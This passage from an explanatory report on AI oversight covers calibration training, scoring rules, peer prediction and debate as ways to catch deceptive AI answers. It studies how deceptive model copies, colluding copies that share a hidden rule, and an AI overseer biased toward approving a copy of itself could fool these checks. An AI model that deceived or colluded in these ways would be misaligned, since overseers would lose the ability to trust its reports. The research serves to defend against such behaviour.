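A calibration test done before such training quickly goes out of date. The judge's confidence may have been accurate for the model's old answers, but training has changed those answers, partly by favoring ones the judge overrates. Any recalibration formula fitted to the old answers fails for the same reason. The overseer needs to collect a fresh sample of the trained model's answers and check them without relying on the judge, for example by running the code. Asking a second judge that played no part in the training is easier, but if it shares the first judge's confident errors, it will accept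 many of the same wrong answers.

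## Feedback that improves or spoils calibration

An overseer can learn from feedback once someone has checked her verdicts. With outcome feedback, she learns whether a particular verdict was right. Calibration feedback compares her confidence with her record, for example "you were right 70% of the time when you said 90%". Most lie-detection training instead teaches cues to lying, such as missing detail.

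Outcome feedback alone is a poor way to discover overconfidence. An overseer who gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence should expect two errors. If she makes four, she will notice only if she has kept track of both her confidence and her errors. Outcomes can even make people more confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite research on hindsight bias, people's tendency to feel, once they learn an answer, that they knew it all along. Praise unrelated to accuracy is worse, as with the mistaken eyewitnesses who were told they had picked the suspect.

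*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with calibration feedback and two other kinds of performance feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to overstate probabilities.

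### Calibration training

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Participants learned a lot, but almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A three-session version showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants already seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training.

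Such a sudden improvement suggests that people learned a simple correction, such as saying 70% when they felt 90% sure, rather than a better sense of which answers were likely to be wrong. Anyone with an overseer's record can make that correction for her, so training is most useful when she has to act on her own confidence, for instance when deciding which answers to investigate.

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who learn calibration on the job. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Kelly and Mandel mention racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other well-calibrated groups. All three groups get timely feedback, but they also make the same kind of judgment repeatedly,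 so feedback may not fully explain their calibration.

Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to training. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed the tournament's first three years, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date.

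The hour-long online training came before the first forecast. It explained how to think in probabilities, warned against overconfidence, and included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been. Among people who worked alone, untrained forecasters were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time. Trained forecasters were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time. The training cut overconfidence from about 4 points to 2, and roughly two thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence. In teams, overconfidence was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

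Experience did not have the same effect. Forecasters in their second or third year were about as well calibrated as newcomers, although everyone regularly received Brier scores. One possible reason is that a Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster is too confident or too hesitant. The 7.8% of forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covered all four years and found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference. The training also taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before. In the last year, forecasts were more accurate when people said they had used such comparisons, though this may be because careful forecasters used them more. An overseer judging a rare event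 such as deception would need the same habit.

### Whether the gains carry over

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The tournament training carried over better, as an hour of general instruction helped with questions on many subjects over the following year. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) also found some transfer. In that study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of general training in an app modestly reduced overconfidence, although the study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students.

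Lower confidence may be the only effect of calibration training that carries over to other questions. Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial course of three to four hours and tested them on city populations before and after it. In one task, the analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and much better calibrated after it. In the other task, they said whether a statement comparing two cities was true, and how sure they were. They were underconfident on this task before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The study had no untrained group, but better self-knowledge does not easily explain why calibration improved on one task and worsened on the other.

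When lies are rare, an overseer who gives every verdict the same confidence can be too hesitant about her "true" verdicts and too confident about her "lie" verdicts, as an earlier example showed. Feedback that taught her to be less confident overall would make her even more hesitant about the "true" ones, so her feedback should cover the two kinds of verdict separately.

Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two cities and said how confident they were. One group learned whether each choice was right. Another also received a score based on their confidence and, after each block of questions, a report on whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither kind of feedback helped. Martin and Mandel note that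 successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. The lack of such sessions can't fully explain the result, because the tournament training was a single hour online.

### Training people to detect lies

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 experiments with 3,614 participants. On average, trained judges were more accurate than untrained ones by 0.33 standard deviations. Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that one standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so this would raise accuracy from 54% to about 57%. The effect depended on the type of training:

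| Training | Experiments | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says, such as the amount of detail | 7 | 0.65 |
| A mixture of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Body language and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback only | 4 | 0.19 |

Feedback alone barely helped. Without one unusually successful experiment, its effect fell to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people learned whether they were wrong but not which cue had misled them. Three experiments that combined feedback with instruction about cues had effects of 0.49 or more, but three are too few to rely on.

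These averages are probably somewhat too high, because published experiments had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.20 for unpublished ones. The benefit of training in body language looks especially doubtful. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* (Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 90 people to training in reading fleeting facial expressions, a sham training or no training. The trained group judged five videos no better than the other groups did.

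Training also seems to make people more suspicious. In the 11 experiments that reported lies and truths separately, it improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by only 0.06, a gain that could be due to chance. Trained judges caught more lies and accused about as many honest speakers, so they must have called more statements lies overall. Greater suspicion alone would have made them worse at recognising truths, so they apparently gained some skill as well.

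Hauch and colleagues could not test for this shift directly, because most experiments did not report how often people answered "lie". But they describe a 2009 study in which Masip and colleagues taught people useless cues. Those who learned supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, and those who learned supposed signs of honesty called more statements true.

The meta-analysis did not include confidence, and few trials have measured it. In one that did, the Reid technique experiment described earlier, training made people more confident and less accurate. Even successful training justifies only a small rise in confidence. If a judge learns to catch 53% of lies instead of 47% and still accuses 39% of honest speakers, her "lie" verdicts will be right 58% of the time instead of 55%, assuming half of all statements are lies. If the course makes her 10 points more confident, her calibration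 gets worse even though she is more accurate.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

An overseer can also learn how to interpret an AI system's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI said was more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

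The AI was right half the time for every participant, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. Participants should have believed the AI when its confidence was above the cut-off in the table, or, in the last row, below it.

| AI's confidence | Best cut-off | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 25% | 62% | 88% |
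| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned quickly to discount an overconfident AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. But 44% of participants failed to learn the reversed pattern, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other patterns. Li and Steyvers defined failure as not exceeding 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds.

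Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person converts the AI's stated confidence into a belief about whether it is right:

ln(odds that the AI is right) = b + w × ln(odds the AI states)

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight she gives to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, she takes its confidence at face value. After each round she calculates an error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability she had given. She then adjusts both numbers:

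new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × ln(odds the AI states)

Participants began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. If the AI gives 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1, and their logarithm is 2.20. A participant's log odds are then 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so she thinks the AI has an 89% chance of being right.

The AI turns out to be wrong, so her error is −0.89. When an overconfident AI was wrong, the average learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Her b falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and w to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59. The next time the AI says 90%, she will believe it with a probability of 82%, and her trust when it says 50% falls from 65% to 55%. By the last round, the average b with the overconfident AI was −1.9, so people treated a stated 50% as only a 13% chance of being right.

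People who learned the reversed pattern ended with an average w of −2.15, meaning they treated high confidence as a sign of error. Those who failed to learn it ended with w near zero and ignored the AI's confidence. An overseer could face a reversed pattern if an AI system sounds most confident when it is lying, and these results suggest that many people would be slow to notice.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in several ways. The AI's confidence was such a good signal that someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. The pattern also never changed, whereas a deceptive system might change its behaviour once the overseer had learned to read it. And participants learned the truth after every round, which overseers rarely do. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants knew how far to trust their own verdicts, because they never stated their confidence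 in them.

### When reviewers check only suspicious answers

A company usually investigates the answers that its overseer flags and uses the rest. Suppose the overseer reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. She flags 50, giving each an 80% chance of being deceptive, and accepts the other 950 with 99% confidence that each is honest. Investigators find that 40 of the 50 flagged answers were deceptive, so her record looks perfectly calibrated.

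But she has accepted the other 60 deceptive answers. At 99% confidence, she should have expected about nine or ten of the 950 answers she accepted to be deceptive. Her record of flags would be the same if she had missed only five, so nobody can tell from it whether she catches most lies or fewer than half.

She can't learn from this record either. Suppose she adjusts her general level of suspicion by the rule in Li and Steyvers's model, with equal learning rates for all errors. Each of the 40 correct flags gives an error of +0.2 and each of the ten false alarms an error of −0.8, so they cancel out and her suspicion doesn't change. Nobody checked the 950 answers she accepted, whose errors would have totalled about +50 and made her much more suspicious.

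The investigators may also miss lies. If they recognise only 30 of the 40 deceptive answers she flagged, they will tell her that her 80% should have been 60%. Her 80% was accurate, so this feedback would make her underconfident.

Checking even 50 of the accepted answers at random would help. On average, about three of them would be deceptive, whereas her confidence implies 0.5. But if only one accepted answer in 1,000 were deceptive, investigators would have to check about 1,000 to find a single case. (The next section uses random audits as a basis for payment.)

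Late outcomes cause a different problem. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that people who learn every outcome before making their next judgment should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, people judging a set of interchangeable events should expect to be well calibrated only if they think the events are independent.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that system B is honest in all of its next 100 answers, and a 20% chance that it lies in all of them. If she learns nothing until the end, she will reasonably say "80% honest" 100 times. She will then look underconfident by 20 points if the answers are all honest, or overconfident by 80 if they are all lies. If she instead learned right away whether the first answer was honest, she could correct her other 99 estimates.

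### Planted test cases

Testers can plant cases with known answers among the overseer's ordinary work. They might take an old version of the software with a known fault in the login page and instruct system B to deny the fault. The engineer gives her verdict and her confidence without knowing it is a test. She learns the answer straight afterwards, so she gets feedback on the lies she accepts as well as the ones she flags. If the overseer is an AI model, its developers can use the same cases to recalibrate its scores.

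The tests need to include honest answers as well as lies, or the overseer will learn only to be more suspicious. If lies are much more common in the tests than in her ordinary work, the feedback will also make her too confident that the answers she flags are lies. If testers have a reasonable estimate of the real rate of lies, they can correct for this by using her test record to tell her how often her flags would be right at that rate.

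Differences between planted and real lies are harder to correct for. Planted lies may share a style or a favourite subject, which the overseer can learn to recognise from repeated feedback. She could then get better at catching planted lies but not real ones, and her test results would make her too confident in the answers she accepts.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well feedback from planted lies carries over to real ones. Calibration training transfers unevenly, which is a reason to expect some loss. Testers can check for this loss by never giving feedback on one family of planted lies. If the overseer improves on the other planted lies but not on that family, she has probably learned to recognise the tests.

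As a further check, testers can take real lies that were discovered later, mix them with honest answers from the same period, and show them to overseers who don't know how the cases turned out. Discovered lies are probably easier to spot than undiscovered ones, so an overseer who does badly on this check is likely to do worse in her ordinary work.

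## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

An overseer who knows how often she is right at each level of confidence may still have reasons to report a different level. If her company pays a bonus whenever she says she is "at least 90% sure" and is right, she has an incentive to say so about every judgment, whatever she believes. Brier saw this problem in weather forecasting, where forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason for "hedging".

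A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a reward or a loss. It is proper if no other report gives an overseer a better expected result than stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

### Why the quadratic rule rewards honesty

The quadratic rule charges the overseer the squared gap that makes up the Brier score. Suppose the engineer believes with probability q that system A is right about the login page, and reports p. Her expected loss then splits into the same two parts as the average squared error did earlier:

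q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the quadratic rule is strictly proper.

The logarithmic rule charges her −ln p if A is right and −ln(1 − p) if A is wrong. It is strictly proper too. A linear rule, which charges the plain gap instead of the squared one, looks just as reasonable but is not proper. The table shows what an overseer who believes 55% should expect to lose:

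| She reports | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.69 | 0.495 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.45 | infinite | 0.45 |

Under the linear rule, her expected loss is q − (2q − 1)p. If q is above 50%, this falls as p rises, so she should report 100%. If q is below 50%, she should report 0%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that a similar linear score for forecasts of quantities such as temperature fails in the same way, despite its intuitive appeal.

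There are infinitely many proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a recipe for constructing them that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971. The recipe starts with a curve that bends upwards, with the overseer's belief on the horizontal axis and the reward she expects from honesty on the vertical axis. Each report p corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line's height at 100% is her reward if the event happens, and its height at 0% is her reward if it doesn't. Her expected reward is the line's height at her true belief. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere except at p, so her expected reward is highest when she reports her true belief.

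According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage, whose interests went beyond forecasting, used these scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief.

### What a proper rule cannot supply

A proper scoring rule gets the overseer to report her belief, but it gives her no evidence. If her impressions of the systems' honesty justify only 55% confidence, even the best rule will get her to report 55%.

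A scoring rule can give an overseer a reason to look for evidence. Suppose she earns $100 × (1 − squared gap) for each judgment, where the gap is between the probability she gives that a system is right and the truth (1 if it is right, 0 if it isn't). If she has no idea which system is right, she should say 50%, which earns her $75. A test that is right 90% of the time would let her say 90% and expect $91, so the test is worth $16 to her. If running it takes effort she values at $20, she will skip it and honestly report 50%.

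Other rules reward effort more. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "V-shaped" rule that earlier researchers had found best for getting someone to do a fixed piece of work before reporting. In this example it would pay $100 if she leans towards the right answer, nothing if she leans towards the wrong one, and $50 if she stays at 50%. The test would then raise her expected pay from $50 to $90. But she would earn the same by saying 51% as by saying 99%, so the company would learn which system she believes but not how strongly.

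The quadratic rule also penalizes small exaggerations only lightly. An overseer who is 55% confident but reports 60% expects to lose just 25 cents of her $100.

### Risk, contests and conflicts of interest

The proof assumes that the overseer wants to maximize her average pay. If she dislikes risk, she may move her report towards 50%, which makes her pay steadier but lowers its average. For example, if her satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay from each judgment and she believes 80%, she does best by reporting about 74%. She would look underconfident even though she knows exactly how reliable she is.

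A lottery removes this distortion. The company gives her an 84% chance of winning $100 instead of paying her $84. She can only win or lose, so however she feels about risk, she wants the highest chance of winning, which she gets by reporting her true confidence.

Contests, by contrast, give forecasters a reason to misstate their confidence. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then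 searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

A company creates the same incentive when it tests several AI overseers and keeps only the one with the best Brier score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly the best policy. Their solution is another lottery. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize, and half the difference between their scores is added to the better scorer's chance and subtracted from the other's. A forecaster can't affect her rival's score, so she does best by maximizing her own, which she does by forecasting honestly.

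In the example, the honest 80% forecaster would have a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happened and 58.5% if it didn't. One such draw is weak evidence of who is better. If there is a draw for each of many events and the prize goes to whoever wins the most draws, the most accurate forecaster will almost always get it. But honesty is then guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters believe the events are independent. An overseer judging 100 answers from one AI system can't believe that, because a single proven lie should change her view of the rest.

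Adjusting scores for difficulty can also give forecasters a reason to misreport. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting score is generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

Overseers who gain from approving a system are a more serious problem. Suppose the overseer earns $100 × (1 − squared gap) as before, plus a $4 bonus whenever she says an answer is at least 95% likely to be honest, because the company can then ship its product. If she believes the probability is 80%, saying 95% lowers her expected score by only $2.25, so she will say 95% to get the bonus. She will do the same whenever her true belief is between 75% and 95%.

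The company could narrow that range to between 90% and 95% by making the scored payment 16 times as large, but abolishing the bonus would be cheaper. An unusually high number of reports exactly at the approval threshold would be a warning sign.

An AI overseer's training reward takes the place of pay, and the same calculation applies if that reward depends partly on approvals. An overseer that has its own reasons to want a system approved, perhaps because the system is a copy of itself, might accept a bad score on the few cases that matter most to it, and a scoring rule with penalties of ordinary size would not prevent that.

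### From a probability to a decision

Even an overseer with no personal stake may misreport her estimate if she distrusts whoever will act on it. If she believes an update carries a 5% risk and fears that her manager will approve it, she may report 30%. It is better for her to report what she believes and for the company to decide in advance when to block an update.

That rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the update is unsafe. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and approving it is a mistake with probability p. Blocking is therefore cheaper on average when:

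p > cost of blocking a safe update / (cost of blocking a safe update + cost of approving an unsafe one)

If a needless delay costs $2,000 and a break-in costs $98,000, the company should block any update that is more than 2% likely to be unsafe. The engineer was 80% confident in system A's answer that the login page was safe. That leaves a 20% chance that the page is unsafe, so the company should block the update even though she thinks A's answer is probably right.

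The company may have a third option, such as a $500 test that would settle the question. Approving without the test costs $98,000 × p on average, and blocking without it costs $2,000 × (1 − p), so the test is the cheapest choice when p is between about 0.5% and 75%. The company could not tell from a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" whether p was in that range.

Thresholds can also help a company choose a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery present a result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which implies that a proper rule in effect adds up the losses from decisions like this one over many possible thresholds. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a 2% threshold about 13 times as much weight as a 50% threshold.

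The difference between the quadratic and logarithmic rules matters when deception is rare. If an overseer believes that an answer has a 0.1% chance of being a lie but reports 1%, her expected quadratic loss rises by 8% and her expected logarithmic loss by 85%. The logarithmic rule therefore suits a company with a threshold of 2% better, as long as it forbids reports of exactly 0% or 100%, where a single mistake would produce an infinite loss.

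### Paying on random audits

Scoring a prediction requires knowing the outcome, and a company can't afford to investigate every answer. In the peer grading that Lu and colleagues study, students predict whether their classmates' homework is correct, and the instructor checks only some of it. The students' predictions about the checked homework can then be scored with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the company waits until the overseer has reported, then picks one case in 20 at random and charges her only for those. This divides the expected loss from every possible report by 20, so the report with the smallest expected loss stays the same, and she still does best by reporting her true confidence.

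But the penalty for dishonesty is also 20 times smaller, and a modest bonus for approvals could outweigh it. The company can restore the penalty by multiplying the loss on each audited case by 20:

(1/20) × 20 × loss = loss

This makes the overseer's pay less predictable, which is another reason to pay her in lottery chances. The audits must also include updates that the company blocked, or she will lose nothing by calling a safe update unsafe.

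The calculation fails if her report affects the chance of an audit. Suppose the company audits each answer with the probability she gives that it is a lie, so an answer she rates at 30% has a 30% chance of an audit. It pays her $100 × (1 − squared gap) for each audited answer and nothing for the others. If she believes an answer is 10% likely to be a lie and says so, she can expect to earn about $9. She does best by saying 62%, which raises her expected pay to about $40. If the company instead charged her for errors, she would say 0% every time, because the company would then audit nothing and never charge her.

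One remedy is to divide the payment by the chance of an audit, so that an audited answer that had a 10% chance of being chosen counts ten times. This works only if every answer has some chance of an audit, and an answer with a one in 1,000 chance would have to count 1,000 times. Running two sets of checks is simpler. The company can investigate suspicious answers for safety without scoring the overseer on them, and score her only on cases chosen at random.

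Overseers may also write reviews instead of stating probabilities. Lu and colleagues use a language model to work out whether a student's review agrees with, disagrees with or ignores each point in the instructor's review, and they apply a proper scoring rule to each point. The students in their data hardly ever hedged, so the method treats every opinion as certain, and it would treat an overseer's "probably" the same way.

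### Scoring without a known answer

Sometimes nobody can find out the right answer, even in an audit. Peer prediction scores one respondent by how well its answer helps to predict another's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models in the following steps:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately.
2. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant D was to give the answer it gave.
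3. The expert reads participant C's answer and estimates the same probability again.
4. C's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The steps repeat for every pair of participants and every expert, and C's scores are added up.

The expert can receive a score too, under the logarithmic rule, so that it has a reason to estimate honestly.

Suppose C and D each review software updates for faults. One update in ten has a fault, and each reviewer independently gets 80% of updates right. D will report a fault in about 26% of all updates, but in about 38% of the updates where C reported one.

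If the company simply paid the reviewers for agreeing, C would have a reason to hide any fault it found, because D would still say "no fault" 62% of the time. Peer prediction gives C these scores instead:

| C says | D says "fault" | D says "no fault" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| "No fault" | −0.18 | +0.06 |

Agreeing on the rarer answer scores higher because it is more surprising. When C finds a fault, it expects to score 0.037 by reporting it and −0.036 by hiding it. When it finds none, it expects to score 0.005 by saying so and −0.060 by inventing one. C therefore expects to score highest by reporting honestly, even though nobody ever finds out which updates had faults.

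Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If everyone else is honest, no participant or expert can expect to gain by being dishonest, and no other stable arrangement gives any of them a higher expected score, though another may give an equal one. For example, if C and D both swapped the words "fault" and "no fault" and the expert knew it, their scores would be the same.

The theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. The second theorem shows that honesty is approximately the best policy if there are enough participants and experts and their starting beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. A handful of models trained on much the same internet text may not meet these conditions either.

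### Experiments with deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions in subjects from mathematics to law. In the main tests of deception, the participants in each group were copies of one model, some told to answer honestly and others to deceive. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had up to 27 billion.

For comparison, the same small models acted as ordinary judges that rated the answers directly. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

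Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert does better because it has to rely on C's answer, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does real damage. A strong expert can mostly predict D's answer by itself, so C's answer makes little difference.

In a further test, the method scored an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model on each question. The honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. With an expert of 360 million parameters and participants of 7 billion, it scored higher on 79%. If an engineer knew that exactly one of two such copies was deceiving her, she could be about 79% confident that it was the lower-scoring one.

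The scores can also serve as a reward in training. The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. The model regained most of the lost accuracy. Training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

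Peer prediction was a weaker guide to whether individual answers were correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters, but −0.04 and −0.16 with experts of 3 and 7 billion, where higher-scoring answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, and an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached only 0.24. When averaged by subject, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

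### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler test. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source, such as the same news article. Half of the pairs do. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises, plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% of the same-source pairs and rejects 90% of the others, the score is 0.7.

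The method relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that a system can't increase the information its answer shares with another's by distorting or withholding what it knows about the source. This guarantee doesn't apply when a model simply judges which answer is better.

Robertson and Koyejo tested this on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, some written faithfully and others lazily or with deliberate distortions. They also made superficial changes to some texts, such as capitalizing letters or adding padding. On altered summaries of Reddit posts, the method's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76, while the same language model, acting as an ordinary judge with access to the original post, scored between 0.54 and 0.67. On unaltered reviews of scientific papers, the method reached only 0.54, barely above chance.

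Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who developed two rival methods, later compared Robertson and Koyejo's method with four model judges in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They rewrote texts without adding relevant information, for example by making every claim sound stronger. The model judges gave the rewritten texts significantly higher scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, while Robertson and Koyejo's method never did. But when the researchers made texts worse, for example by deleting sentences, that method failed to lower its score significantly in 15 of 37 tests.

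Some of those failures matter a great deal for adjudication. In two collections of peer reviews, the method did not penalize reviews whose overall verdict had been reversed. A reversed review still discusses the same paper, just as "the login page is safe" and "the login page is unsafe" concern the same update, so the engineer can't use this method to decide which claim to believe.

Xu and colleagues found that a version of the method that checks each statement separately did much better. It failed only 3 of the 37 tests, none of which involved a reversed verdict, and it still resisted all 30 manipulations.

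### When systems share a false answer

All these methods reward answers that help to predict other answers, and answers can do that for reasons other than being true. Suppose reviewers C and D are copies of a model that secretly ignores the code and instead says "fault" whenever the update comes from a particular supplier, which accounts for 26% of updates. They say "fault" exactly as often as before, so nothing looks unusual, but now they always agree. Once the expert has learned how their answers correlate, their average score rises from about 0.013 for honest work to 0.57.

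If the supplier's updates have no more faults than anyone else's, an honest third reviewer would score about zero, because its answers would not help predict C's and D's. The company would then keep the two useless reviewers and dismiss the good one.

The theorems don't rule this out. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem shows only that one participant can't gain by deceiving while the others stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues say that it doesn't cover collusion. Robertson and Koyejo likewise exclude systems that coordinate through a shared signal. They also state that their method measures the information an answer shares with other answers, not whether it is correct. Xu and colleagues assume that two responses are related only through the task itself, which is false for two copies with the same hidden rule.

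Qiu and colleagues tested a simple version of the problem with four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were inconsistent when three were.

Those deceptive copies had only been told to deceive and had no agreed story. Copies that shared a hidden goal could give the same false answer every time, which should be harder to detect.

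Using participants from different developers reduces the problem. Qiu and colleagues used models from several families and found that weak experts still did well, even with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They found the same when the deceptive participant was the model from Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, a model that had not been told to mislead. But leading models from different companies share many errors, and peer prediction would reward those errors as if they were knowledge.

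A company could test for this weakness by adding questions whose answers it knows, especially ones that the models tend to get wrong in the same way. If false answers score as well as true ones, the company should not treat a high score on other questions as evidence of honesty.

Peer prediction scores also give only a ranking of answers, so an overseer would have to recalibrate them against known answers to state a probability. A company that can audit even a few randomly chosen cases should base the overseer's pay on those cases and use peer prediction to choose which other answers to investigate.

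## Debate, consultancy and panels of judges

The engineer could have A and B argue about the login page instead of only reading what they wrote about it. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. In consultancy, the judge questions one system that defends a single answer. Researchers usually assign that answer so that it is wrong half the time. They use consultancy mainly for comparison, because it resembles asking one assistant that may be misleading you.

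*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems that know more than their judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system that expects its opponent to expose false claims has a reason not to make them.

### Why a second side might help

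Suppose a system makes a convincing case 90% of the time when it defends the right answer and 70% of the time when it defends a wrong one. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a judge who hears one convincing consultant should be only 56% confident that the consultant's answer is right (90/160). She must remember, without any reminder during the session, that most consultants defending wrong answers also sound convincing.

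In a debate, both cases convince the overseer 63% of the time, and she can then see that she should report 50% confidence in each. When only one case convinces her, it is right 79% of the time.

An ideal judge would be right 60% of the time with either debate or consultancy, but her Brier score would be slightly better after debates (0.221 instead of 0.234) because she could tell more clearly which disputes she can't settle. Real judges might benefit more from debate, since they are more likely than an ideal judge to forget about the side that a consultancy leaves out.

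Rebuttals can also raise accuracy. In this example, accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the shares of right and wrong cases that stay convincing. If rebuttals reduced the share for wrong cases from 70% to 40%, the judge would be right 75% of the time. If they also reduced the share for right cases by the same amount, they would not improve her accuracy.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

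Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The debaters, many of them from a university debate team, could show the judge short quotations that the software certified as genuine. Judges gave probabilities and were scored with a logarithmic rule, with a small penalty for each extra round.

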